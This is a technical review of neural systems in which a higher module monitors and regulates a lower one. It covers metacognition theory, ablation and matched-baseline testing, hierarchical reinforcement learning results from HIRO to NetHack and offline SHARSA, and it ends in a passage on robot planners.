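# Neural networks that monitor and regulate other networks: designs, and evidence on whether they help

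## What a higher module does, and how to test whether it helps

Some machine-learning systems have two levels. The lower module does the task, which may be perceiving, predicting, writing text or moving a robot's joints. The higher module reads the lower module's internal states or outputs and influences what it does, for example by setting it a goal, blocking part of its computation, adjusting how it learns or stopping it. Researchers have built such systems for robots, vision, game-playing agents and language models. Some wanted to make long tasks learnable, and others wanted a machine that could detect and correct its own errors.

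The idea has a counterpart in psychology, metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. It is hard to test whether a higher module improves an artificial system, because adding one usually also adds parameters, computation, training data or an extra training objective, and any of these might produce the gain.

### Object level and meta level

AI researchers who write about metacognition often start from the account of how people manage their own memory that the psychologists Nelson and Narens gave in *Metamemory* (1990). They divided thinking into an object level, such as a search through memory for a name, and a meta level that supervises it. Monitoring carries information about the state of the object level up to the meta level. Control runs downward and starts, continues or ends something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compared the pair to a telephone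 handset, with listening as monitoring and speaking as control. The meta level must also contain a model of the object level, while the object level has no model of the meta level. This asymmetry makes one level higher than the other. In a neural system, the object level corresponds to the lower module and the meta level to the higher one. "Regulation" is a useful name for the downward flow, since "control" already has several meanings in robotics.

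A student preparing for an exam illustrates both flows. The student judges how well they have learned an item, compares that judgement with the level the exam will require, and either keeps studying or moves on. The judgement is monitoring, and the decision to keep studying or move on is regulation. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled 49% of the items. They had overestimated how well they knew the items, so a sound stopping rule ended their study too early.

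Either flow can exist without the other. Nelson and Narens described a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and another that acts without any feedback. They contrasted both with a symmetrical case in which two department chairmen tell each other about their departments and neither is the meta level. Oh and Gobet (2025) rewrote the theory as algorithms for language models in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* and kept the two flows logically independent. Their paper contains no experiments.

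A system can also show metacognitive behaviour without a second level. *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012) points out that a person's confidence in a decision may rest on the same evidence that produced the decision, so a confidence report alone does not prove that the brain represents its own choice separately. Brain damage that makes confidence less accurate without impairing task performance does suggest some separate representation. The same ambiguity affects definitions of machine metacognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy from Google DeepMind, divides metacognition into self-knowledge, monitoring and control, and defines all three by what a system can accomplish, whatever its mechanism, so a single network could qualify. The claim that a system has a higher module concerns how engineers built it, and needs separate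 evidence.

### Networks, activations and policies

A neural network turns numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into other numbers by passing them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A network is frozen when engineers hold its weights fixed while training another module on top of it.

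A recurrent network carries some of its activations over from one time step to the next, which gives it a memory. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, information passes from layer to layer in a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model writes by producing one token, appending it to the text and running again on the longer text.

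Two common tools, probes and steering, correspond to the two flows in their simplest form. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is a question. Steering changes the activations while the network runs to change its behaviour, for instance by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream.

Many two-level systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps each situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. A two-level system has two policies: the higher one might issue an instruction every ten steps, and the lower one chooses the individual actions in between.

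### Four questions to ask of any design

In an invented example, a small network, the driver, steers a cart through a warehouse. It receives camera images and outputs wheel speeds ten times a second. A second network, the supervisor, receives the activations of the driver's middle layer once a second and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The cart multiplies the driver's wheel speeds by that number. When the driver's activations resemble those that came before past collisions, the number falls and the cart slows down.

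We can describe a higher module by what it reads, what it changes, how it is trained, and whether it acts while the system runs or only during training. Here the supervisor reads activations and changes the final speed but not the driver's computation. It was trained by reward with the driver frozen, and it acts while the cart is moving.

Each answer could have been different. A supervisor that saw only wheel speeds would miss anything in the driver's activations that had not yet affected the wheels. One that altered the driver's activations could change the route as well as the pace. If the makers trained both networks together, the driver could come to depend on the supervisor, which matters for the tests below. The makers might also use a supervisor only in training, to pick out risky practice runs for the driver to repeat, and then remove it. In that case, they could not test whether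 it helped by switching it off in the finished cart.

The example also shows how monitoring and regulation can be separated. If the supervisor's number only goes into a log file, the supervisor monitors the driver but doesn't regulate it. A timer that slows the cart every thirty seconds, whatever the driver is doing, regulates without monitoring. The timer is worth building as a comparison, because if it prevents as many collisions as the supervisor does, the benefit came from driving more slowly and the monitoring added nothing.

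### What advocates expect

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, make the broadest case for artificial metacognition in their opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines*. They start from human wisdom. When no calculation can settle a problem, people rely on rules of thumb, stories and formal procedures, which often conflict. People use metacognition to look for missing inputs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the outcome is plausible. Johnson and colleagues argue that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition, and that improving it would bring four benefits.

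One expected benefit is robustness, meaning similar outputs for similar inputs, no systematic error, and flexibility with new inputs. This flexibility includes what machine-learning researchers call transfer, which is applying what was learned in one setting to another. They also expect systems to be easier to explain, because justifying a decision requires some access to how it was made, and to cooperate better, because cooperation depends on knowing what a partner can do. Safety would improve with calibrated confidence and continual self-monitoring, which could identify high-risk moments before a failure. They suggest building such systems with, for example, controller modules that govern task-specific ones, or checkpoints inside a language model that pause its output when uncertainty crosses a threshold.

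Johnson and colleagues give two reasons to add a module rather than train the existing network harder. First, training normally scores a model's outputs and not its reasoning, so it can reward a good answer reached by bad reasoning. Second, a language model produces one token at a time, with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones during a pass, which may make it poorly suited to reflecting on its own processing. Many reasoning systems write an answer first and verify it afterwards. Oh and Gobet instead propose monitoring before the writing begins. They cite a performance loss of nearly 20% when a model commits to a poor opening, from which it seldom recovers through later checking.

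These are predictions, and most rest on an analogy with people. The advocates themselves consider the prediction about explanation the weakest. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that language models often give explanations that don't match the computation behind them, and they allow that human introspection may also be after-the-fact storytelling. In that case, better metacognition would make explanations more useful without making them more accurate.

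A monitor's own accuracy is weak evidence of whether it helps, so tests should compare the whole system's performance with and without it. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, an overview presented at the AAAI conference, Shakarian (2026) reports that the field has made the most progress on detecting errors and has done very little on allocating computing effort. Shakarian warns that a very accurate error detector need not raise a classifier's overall accuracy. Knowing that a label is wrong does not reveal which of the remaining labels is right. Conversely, in one system that Shakarian cites, fewer than half of the flagged errors were real (a precision of 0.488), yet the system, which passed flagged cases to a stronger language model, reached an accuracy of 0.877.

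### Three tests of where a gain comes from

That measurement is easy to get wrong. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists crediting gains to the wrong cause among the field's recurring faults. In one of its examples, researchers had credited new network designs for a series of published improvements to language models. A later study traced the improvements to better tuning of training settings and found that a recurrent network hardly changed since 1997 performed best when tuned with the same care.

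The usual remedy is ablation, which means removing or disabling one component and measuring the loss in performance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that ablation is needed because a typical new method is a bundle of parts, and its headline result does not show which part produced the improvement. But a plain ablation can also lead to the wrong conclusion about which part helped. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the makers of the warehouse cart trained driver and supervisor together and then measured five versions.

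| Version | Deliveries without a collision |
|---|---|
| Driver and supervisor | 80% |
| Same system, supervisor switched off after training | 50% |
| Driver trained alone from the start | 68% |
| Larger driver trained alone, matched in parameters, computation, tuning and amount of data | 74% |
| Larger driver, with part of its data replaced by runs that the two-level system collected | 79% |

In the ablation, shown in the first two rows, removing the supervisor lowers the score by 30 points. Of these, 18 arise because the driver had learned to leave braking to the supervisor; a driver that never had a supervisor scores 68%. Extra size, computation and tuning account for another 6 points, and better training data for 5. The remaining point is within the variation expected from chance, which is typically about two points for each figure with 400 test deliveries per version.

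The fourth row is a matched baseline, a system without the higher module but with about the same number of parameters, amount of computation and data. It should also receive the same tuning effort. Perfect matching is often impossible. For example, a large supervisor that runs once a second adds many parameters but little computation, so a baseline that matches one quantity won't match the other. A careful study would report both quantities.

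Ablation can also understate what a component contributes. Suppose the cart has an emergency brake that catches most of what the supervisor would have caught. Removing either one lowers the score by 2 points and removing both lowers it by 25, so removing one at a time makes each look almost useless. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* describes a complementary procedure, adding components to the baseline one at a time, and cautions that even a clean ablation holds only for the benchmark used. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and also recommend robustness checks and close study of the errors.

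The side-effect test, in the last row of the table, keeps something the higher module produced and removes the module. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained a one-level "shadow" agent alongside a two-level agent, drawing 30% of the shadow agent's training data from the two-level agent's experience and 70% from its own. The shadow agent should do about as well as the two-level agent if the hierarchy helps by gathering better experience, but fall behind if the hierarchy makes learning itself easier. Similarly, when a supervisor comes with an extra training objective, such as predicting collisions, one can train the driver on that objective without the supervisor and see how much of the gain remains.

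Borrowing another network's data can cause problems. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents with the same architecture on the same batches in the same order. Only the active agent acted in the environment, and the passive agent learned from the resulting data. Across 57 Atari games and several other settings, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active one. In another version, the passive agent started as a copy of a trained agent and learned from fresh data generated by the frozen original. Its performance still declined rapidly in all but the easiest games.

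Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of this to faulty extrapolation. The active agent seldom takes some actions, so the data contain few examples of them, and the passive network may overrate them. An active agent that overrated an action would try it and learn that it was worse than estimated. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls this a self-correction mechanism and uses the same kind of pairing to study agents that learn a model of their environment.

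In side-effect tests, a success is easier to interpret than a failure. If a one-level agent succeeds on borrowed data, that is good evidence that the higher module is dispensable once the data exist. An agent that fails may have needed the higher module, or may only have needed to act for itself. In the design by Nachum and colleagues, 70% of the shadow agent's data is its own experience, which reduces this problem because the agent can act on its mistakes and see the results.

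### Generalisation and controllability

Generalisation matters as well as the score on familiar tasks. In its narrow technical sense, it means success on new examples of the kind seen in training. In a looser sense, closer to transfer, it means success in a different population or setting. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that confusing the two leads people to overestimate what systems can do. The looser sense is usually the interesting one for a two-level system, and researchers can measure it if they choose the new conditions in advance and keep them out of both training and tuning.

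They then need two figures, the score under the new conditions and the drop from the old ones. If the two-level cart falls from 80% to 60% in an unfamiliar warehouse and its matched baseline falls from 74% to 57%, the two-level cart still scores higher in the new building, but it has lost 20 points to the baseline's 17. Its advantage has shrunk from 6 points to 3, which hardly supports a claim that the supervisor helps with novelty in particular. Compositional generalisation, a stricter variety, means success on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, a cart that has practised with heavy loads on dry floors and light loads on wet ones would face a heavy load on a wet floor.

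Controllability is how reliably a person or module can make a system do a specified thing without damaging its other abilities. Measuring it also takes two figures, how often the system complies and how well it still does its other work. Suppose an operator orders the cart to stay below walking pace. One design complies in 95 runs out of 100, and its collision-free deliveries fall from 80% to 78%. Another complies in 99, but its deliveries fall to 40% because it mostly stands still. Judged on compliance alone, the second design would look better.

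Evidence that a higher module can direct a lower one does not show that people can direct the pair. A supervisor may regulate the driver almost perfectly while the operator has no dependable way to influence the supervisor. The cart will then slow down when the supervisor signals it to, but it won't reliably speed up when a person wants it to.

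## Hierarchical reinforcement learning: a manager that sets goals for a worker

Researchers have built two-level reinforcement-learning agents since the early 1990s. The higher module, called the manager or controller, sets goals for the lower one, called the worker. The manager acts less often than the worker, so each of its decisions covers a long run of small actions, an arrangement known as temporal abstraction.

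*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of hierarchical reinforcement learning with a journey from New York to Paris. An agent that controlled only joint movements and tried to reduce its distance to Paris could get stuck in the easternmost corner of its room. A good route often increases the distance for a while, for example by taking the subway to the airport. A manager that could choose goals such as "go to the airport" and "board the plane" would need to make only a few decisions.

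### How much smaller the search becomes

Suppose an agent can move in four directions, acts for 40 steps and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. There are 4^40 possible sequences of moves, or about 1.2 × 10^24. A manager that picks one of five subgoals every ten steps makes four choices, which gives 5^4 = 625 possible sequences of subgoals. If the worker can already reach each subgoal, random trial and error will soon find the right sequence.

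The worker also has to learn how to reach each subgoal. A ten-step stretch allows 4^10 sequences, about a million, so five subgoals involve roughly five million. That is still a tiny fraction of 10^24, but the reduction depends on a good route passing through the available subgoals and on the worker receiving some signal when it reaches one.

The comparison also overstates the hierarchy's advantage. A flat agent (one without a hierarchy) learns how good each situation is and reuses that knowledge whenever the situation recurs, rather than trying out whole sequences. In a maze of 1,000 cells, it needs to learn one good move per cell.

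### Options, goals and their update rules

In the first standard form, the manager chooses from a list of options. An option consists of a policy, a set of situations in which it may start, and a rule for when it ends. The chosen option's policy acts until the rule ends it, and then the manager picks again. In the second form, the goal-conditioned hierarchy, a single worker receives a goal from the manager as an extra input. The goal is usually a list of numbers, such as a position, so the manager is not limited to a fixed set of options.

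Many of these agents learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. After each step, a flat agent moves its estimate towards a target:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. The manager follows the same rule on a longer timescale. If it makes a choice g every c steps, then

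target for Q_high(s, g) = (sum of the next c rewards) + γ Q_high(s″, g″)

where s″ is the situation c steps later and g″ is the manager's next choice. In the implementations that Nachum and colleagues compared, each option's policy learned from the task's reward by the flat rule. The goal-conditioned worker also used the flat rule, but its reward was the negative of its distance to the goal.

The manager's rule carries information about rewards back to earlier steps faster. If a reward arrives at step 40, one-step updates have to carry it back through 40 estimates, while ten-step updates need only four. A flat agent can get some of the same speed from multi-step rewards, by adding up several rewards in its target before relying on its own estimate.

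### Why learned options collapse

Designers can write options by hand or give each one its own reward. A more ambitious approach is to learn the options from the task's reward alone, but this often fails because the controller learns to end every option after one step. Henaff and colleagues call this option degeneracy. The controller then makes a new choice at every step, as a flat policy does, so the temporal abstraction is lost.

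The task's reward does not prevent this, because a controller that chooses again at every step can do anything that a more committed one can, and can also react to surprises. The opposite failure is that one option may learn the whole task, leaving the controller nothing to choose. Option-Critic, a well-known 2017 method, learned both its options and the values of choosing them from the task's reward. According to Henaff and colleagues, it helped mainly when the agent moved to a new task and did not clearly beat a flat policy on the original one.

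Henaff and colleagues' method, Scalable Option Learning, gives each option a separate reward. Its controller chooses an option and a duration, from 1 to 128 steps in powers of two. Training includes an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied choices. Running an option once for 16 steps, twice for 8 steps each or four times for 4 steps each gives the same expected reward apart from discounting, so the bonus favours a spread of durations over the shortest one. In their experiments, the controller chose long durations more often than short ones. Separate rewards also keep the options from becoming copies of each other. Other researchers avoid the problem by looking for abstract actions inside a pretrained model.

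### FeUdal Networks: goals in a learned space

A manager needs a way to represent goals. For a robot in a maze, a goal can be a position, but there is no obvious equivalent for a video game that the agent sees only as pixels. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that learns how to represent goals. The name comes from feudal reinforcement learning, a 1993 proposal by Dayan and Hinton in which managers set subgoals for workers.

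At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. A shared perception network turns the observation into a vector that both modules read.
2. The manager converts this vector into a latent state, which is a point in a space that it learns during training.
3. The manager's recurrent network outputs a goal, which is a direction in that space.
4. The worker adds together the goals from the last c steps and compresses the sum into a short vector, using a learned linear map.
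5. The worker's own recurrent network produces a vector for each possible action. Multiplying these by the compressed goal gives each action a score, and the scores become probabilities.

Learning depends on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. If the goal is (1, 0) and the latent state moves from (2, 2) to (5, 6), the movement is (3, 4), and its cosine similarity to the goal is 0.6. A movement of (6, 8) would also score 0.6, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

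The worker in FeUdal Networks receives an intrinsic reward, averaged over recent goals, for moving the latent state in the directions the manager sets. It also receives the task's reward, which the lower level in Dayan and Hinton's proposal did not.

The manager's update compares its goal with what happened over the next c steps:

change in g(t) ∝ A(t) × gradient of cos(s(t+c) − s(t), g(t))

A(t), the advantage, is the reward that followed minus the reward the manager had predicted. If the reward was higher than predicted, the goal shifts towards the direction in which the latent state actually moved, and if it was lower, the goal shifts away from that direction. The manager can therefore learn which directions lead to more reward without a model of how the worker chooses actions.

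The designers decided against training both modules as one network, in which the worker's errors would adjust the goals directly, because the goals would then become ordinary internal variables with no meaning of their own. They chose directions over positions as goals because a worker can more reliably shift the latent state a little in some direction than reach an arbitrary point. They also expected directions to help with generalisation, since the same direction can be useful in many places.

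Positions can also work as goals. In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), the manager sets target points in a 1,024-dimensional learned space. The paper reports that rewarding the worker with ordinary cosine similarity encouraged it to stay near the origin, where a tiny movement changes direction a great deal. The agent instead uses a version that also rewards matching the target's length.

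The two modules also work on different timescales. In the reimplementation for *HERAKLES* (2025), goals have a horizon of ten steps, and the discount factor is 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. Rewards therefore matter over roughly 100 steps for the worker and 1,000 for the manager. The manager's memory is divided into groups that take turns updating, so each group keeps its contents for several steps.

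The manager receives the same encoded observations as the worker, but not the worker's recurrent state. It monitors the worker only through the results of its behaviour, and regulates it by changing one of its inputs. The evidence that this helps is weak. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a water maze and Atari games as the original experiments. Henaff and colleagues call the reported results promising, but the official code was never released, and they could not find a reimplementation that reproduced them.

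### HIRO: goals as changes in position

HIRO, which *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, uses goals that are easier to interpret. Every c steps, the manager reads the current state and outputs the change it wants. For a simulated robot, that might be "four metres east". As *SHIRO* (2022) sets out, a fixed formula updates the goal between the manager's decisions:

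g(t+1) = s(t) + g(t) − s(t+1)

If the robot starts at (0, 0) with the goal (4, 0) and moves to (1, 0), the remaining goal is (3, 0). The worker's reward is the negative of the remaining distance, here −3, while the manager learns from the task's reward. Because the goals are ordinary coordinates, a person could in principle replace the manager's goal with another. This would be harder in FeUdal Networks, where goals are directions in a learned space that a person can't readily translate into coordinates.

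HIRO stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, which saves time, but the old records become misleading as the worker learns. Suppose that early in training the manager set a goal of four metres east and the worker moved one metre north. The record still links the goal "east" with moving north, although the worker has since learned to go east when given that goal.

HIRO addresses this by rewriting the old goal. It looks for a goal that would make the present worker repeat the stored actions, perhaps "one metre north", and trains the manager as if it had set that goal. In the paper's ablations, training without this correction sometimes did quite well, but the correction brought a significant benefit. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that, in a similar comparison on a U-shaped maze, rewriting goals sped up learning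 and HIRO's way of rewriting them outperformed a simpler one based on hindsight.

### A flat policy can already be optimal

Theory gives a basic reason not to expect much from any of these designs. A problem is Markov if the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. When the agent can observe that whole state, some policy that maps each state to an action is optimal, so no hierarchy can do better. Committing to subgoals may even hurt performance, because the best action depends only on the current state.

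Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, cite a theorem that expresses the trade-off. It concerns regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Over T steps,

total regret = regret in choosing options + T × (best value overall − best value with these options)

The first term can shrink quickly because the controller solves a shorter problem, but the second shrinks only if the options improve. If the options limit the agent to 95% of the best achievable reward, it will keep losing 5% however well the controller learns.

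The objection concerns what a policy can represent, but an agent still has to find a good policy. Any advantage of hierarchy in such a problem must therefore come from learning. The agent might collect more useful experience or learn more from the same experience. When part of the state is hidden, an agent also needs memory, but a flat recurrent network can provide that.

### Testing where the benefit comes from

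Nachum and three of the colleagues with whom he had designed HIRO set out in 2019 to separate these explanations. They used four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant":

- AntMaze: walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor.
- AntPush: push a block aside to reach a target.
- AntBlock: push a small block to a target.
- AntBlockMaze: push a small block to a target in a maze.

Hierarchical agents performed strongly on these tasks, and HIRO did best. Flat agents made almost no progress over ten million steps. The researchers gave the hierarchical agents goals in x–y coordinates, which suit the tasks well, to keep the comparison clean.

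They tested four proposed benefits, two related to training and two to exploration (how the agent tries out unfamiliar behaviour). The table lists their conclusions.

| Proposed benefit | Reasoning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer steps | Rewards propagate back through fewer decisions | Helps, but only because it brings in multi-step rewards |
| Exploring over longer steps | Keeping to one choice for a while takes the agent farther | Helps, even without a hierarchy |
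| Training on meaningful actions | The value of "go there" is easier to learn than the value of a joint torque | Negligible effect |
| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random destinations are more useful than random twitches | Helps, even without a hierarchy |

A random walk shows why longer exploration steps might matter. An agent that picks a new random direction at each of 40 steps typically ends up about √40, or 6.3, step lengths from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, the typical distance is 10 × √4, or 20, step lengths.

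HIRO normally used the same number, c = 10, for how many steps each training update covered and how many steps the agent kept a goal while collecting experience. The first experiment varied the two separately. Training updates that covered more than one step helped, mainly on AntMaze and AntPush, but covering still more steps made no difference. Keeping each goal longer during exploration helped on every task except AntMaze. But even with a new goal at every step, the hierarchy often made real progress where flat agents had made almost none, so temporal abstraction could not explain the whole gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

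The second experiment was the shadow-agent test, in which a flat agent learned partly from the hierarchical agent's data. With multi-step rewards, the shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on AntMaze. Adding up three rewards at a time worked best. A flat agent that had multi-step rewards but collected all its own data made almost no progress, so multi-step rewards alone were not enough.

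The shortfall on AntMaze might mean that the hierarchy made learning itself easier there, or it might reflect the difficulty of learning from another agent's data. A third experiment makes the first explanation less likely, because an agent without a manager matched the hierarchy on AntMaze.

This experiment used two methods, both with multi-step rewards. In Explore & Exploit, one flat agent learned the task while another learned to reach randomly generated positions. Every few steps, the program selected which agent would act, choosing the second 20% of the time. In Switching Ensemble, five flat agents learned the task, and the program switched between them at random. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did so on every task except AntPush.

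The random goals in Explore & Exploit regulate behaviour without any monitoring, like the timer that slows the warehouse cart every thirty seconds. They worked nearly as well as a trained manager's goals, so the manager's choice of goals added little on these tasks. The explorer still shared one advantage with the hierarchical agents, because the researchers had chosen to express its goals as x–y positions. Switching Ensemble did not have this advantage.

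Using separate networks did help. Performance fell when Nachum and colleagues merged the manager and worker into a single network with two outputs. It also fell when they merged the two agents of Explore & Exploit, in which neither agent directs the other.

Jong and colleagues (2008) had already identified exploration as a main benefit of options, in simpler grid worlds. Nachum and colleagues limited their conclusion to the designs and tasks they had tested. They did not measure transfer to new tasks, which they considered a possible advantage of hierarchy. Their robots were simulated, and there are other reasons to run two modules at different speeds on physical robots.

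### NetHack: billions of steps and better controls

Ten million steps is a short training run by current standards, so the flat agents might just have needed more training. Henaff and colleagues tested hierarchy at a much larger scale on NetHack, a game set in a dungeon that changes with every playthrough. Successful games last tens of thousands of steps, and much of the dungeon is hidden from the player.

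Older hierarchical methods are too slow to train for 30 billion game steps. On the researchers' hardware, HIRO processed 55 steps a second, so it would need about 17 years. Scalable Option Learning processed 43,000 a second, compared with 50,000 for a similar flat agent. Scalable Option Learning puts the controller and all the options in one network, with an extra input that indicates which of them should act. This adds only 3% more parameters, so its gains are unlikely to come from extra size.

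The agent had two options, one rewarded for increasing the game score and the other for regaining health. The controller's own reward was the score. Three comparison agents helped to separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of the additional health reward:

- a flat agent with only the score as its reward
- a flat agent with a tuned mixture of score and health rewards
- a hierarchical agent whose options had no rewards of their own

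After 30 billion steps, Scalable Option Learning clearly outperformed the other three methods, which performed about equally, and its score was still rising. The hierarchy and the extra reward helped only when combined.

A smaller task, TreasureDash, shows why switching between aims can help. An agent has 40 steps in a corridor with gold in one direction and a staircase in the other. Each piece of gold earns one point, and taking the stairs earns 20 points and ends the game. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and then take the stairs, for 28 points. Scalable Option Learning came close to 28, while the comparison agents settled at 20 to 23 and did not improve with further training.

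More training did remove the need for hierarchy on other tasks. Flat agents solved all the standard point-mass mazes when trained for long enough. But on a new G-shaped maze, where the agent must first move away from the goal, Scalable Option Learning succeeded about 70% of the time, while the other methods never succeeded.

The options in these tests relied on human knowledge of which rewards would be useful. To test whether this knowledge was essential, Henaff and colleagues replaced the hand-written rewards on two small tasks. They kept the task's reward for one option and rewarded the others for visiting situations that made those options easy to tell apart. The agent learned more slowly but reached a similar final score. It also coped with two irrelevant options, though it again learned more slowly.

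On NetHack, the controller chose the health option more often when the agent was weak or injured, so its choices depended on the situation. But the experiments did not compare it with a controller that switched between the same options at random. Because Switching Ensemble succeeded, that comparison would be needed to show how much the monitoring contributed.

These results also don't rule out exploration as the explanation, because each agent still gathered its own experience. Matthews and colleagues, an overlapping team, examined this directly with a more flexible controller. It sets a weight for each of five rewards instead of picking one option, and the worker tries to maximise the weighted sum. The rewards are for revealing more of the map, returning to an earlier level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. Each weight has three possible settings, so the controller can choose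 from 3^5 = 243 combinations, some of them equivalent. The task itself rewarded revealing the map rather than game score, because an agent can raise its score indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the first level.

This agent learned more slowly than the others at first, but it overtook them after about five billion steps and finished highest at 40 billion. It reliably explored both main branches of the dungeon. It also found Sokoban, a side area that requires going back up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent. When the researchers added more rewards, its performance generally rose, while Scalable Option Learning's fell.

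They then tested whether the controller helped by planning further ahead, in which case its discount factor should matter a great deal. A flat agent's performance improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, equivalent to looking about 2,000 steps ahead, and collapsed at higher values. Changing the controller's discount factor had little effect, and even with a factor close to 0.99, or about 100 steps, the hierarchical agent outperformed the best flat one.

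Matthews and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy improved exploration but not long-term reasoning, which agrees with the 2019 study. Their evidence is less direct. The worker kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout, so the system could still consider rewards about 1,000 steps away. They also did not train a flat agent on the hierarchical agent's data. They suggest that the method can also be seen as automatically tuning extra rewards that can change during a game. A person might be able to direct the worker by adjusting the same weights, for instance by raising the weight on food, but the researchers did not test this.

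### Fixed data, where exploration cannot help

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never collects its own, so exploration cannot explain any difference between two methods trained on the same data. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that require thousands of steps in this setting, with up to a billion recorded steps for each task.

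The four tasks are arranging eight cubes with a robot arm, solving the puzzle Lights Out with 20 buttons, solving it with 24, and walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze. Simple programs generated the data by moving cubes, pressing buttons or walking to places at random. The researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of images and removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data, so the results concern long tasks under familiar conditions.

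No standard flat method solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and none succeeded at all with the cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger was not enough. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to two separate problems with long horizons.

The first is that errors accumulate in the value estimates. A one-step target includes the agent's own estimate for the next situation, so any error there passes into the current estimate and then into earlier ones. If each link in a chain of 4,096 one-step updates added an error of 0.01, the total would be about 41. Updates that cover 64 steps at a time would need only 64 links to span the same distance, and the total would be 0.64.

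Park and colleagues tested this with a simulated combination lock, in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. As they lengthened the lock, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than that of a 64-step agent, and its value estimates were much less accurate. Larger networks and different learning rates made little difference.

The second problem is that a flat policy may have to take the whole layout of the maze into account to choose an action for a distant goal, even when the value estimates are perfect. A hierarchy divides this into two simpler problems: choosing a nearby subgoal and choosing an action that leads there. An optimal flat policy still exists, by the Markov argument, but it may be too complicated for a network to learn.

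The researchers' method, SHARSA, addresses both problems. Its higher policy learns from the data which situations tend to occur 25 or 50 steps later on the way to a goal. It proposes 32 of these situations as subgoals, and a value function trained with multi-step rewards selects the best. The lower policy then imitates recorded actions that led to similar subgoals. A variant, double SHARSA, also proposes 32 actions and selects the best.

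The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over four training runs. The maze figures come from 100 million recorded steps and the others from a billion.

| Task | Flat imitation | Two-level imitation | Flat, one-step rewards | Flat, multi-step rewards | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 0 | 5 | 16 | 71 | 96 | 98 |
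| 24-button puzzle | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 71 | 72 |
| Humanoid maze | 6 | 27 | 36 | 91 | 53 | 68 |

The two flat reinforcement-learning columns differ only in the use of multi-step rewards, which raised success from 16% to 71% on the smaller puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. This supports Nachum and colleagues' finding that a flat agent can get much of the benefit of hierarchical training simply by using multi-step rewards.

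On the cube tasks, by contrast, multi-step rewards did not help, but splitting an imitation policy into two levels raised success from 0% to 27%. Exploration cannot explain this gain, so the choice of subgoals must have made learning easier. Nachum and colleagues had found almost no such effect on the ant tasks. However, the gain came mostly from one of the five test arrangements, where two-level imitation succeeded 84% of the time. Its success rates on the other four ranged from 0% to 29%.

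SHARSA's lead on the puzzles is harder to interpret because SHARSA differs from the flat multi-step agent in how it represents its policy and learns its values, as well as in its hierarchy. Park and colleagues found that a more expressive policy did not help a flat agent with one-step rewards, but they did not combine such a policy with multi-step rewards. SHARSA also selects a new subgoal before every action, so any benefit of its hierarchy does not depend on keeping the same subgoal for many steps.

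In the maze, the flat agent with multi-step rewards beat every hierarchical method. The best hierarchical method learned a flat value function, derived a two-level policy from it, and reached 76%.

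## Robots with a slow planner and a fast motor controller

A robot that walks or handles objects has to adjust its motors many times a second, and a large model is too slow to do this. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without written reasoning, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. The team had to pause the simulator between commands to test direct control of legged robots.

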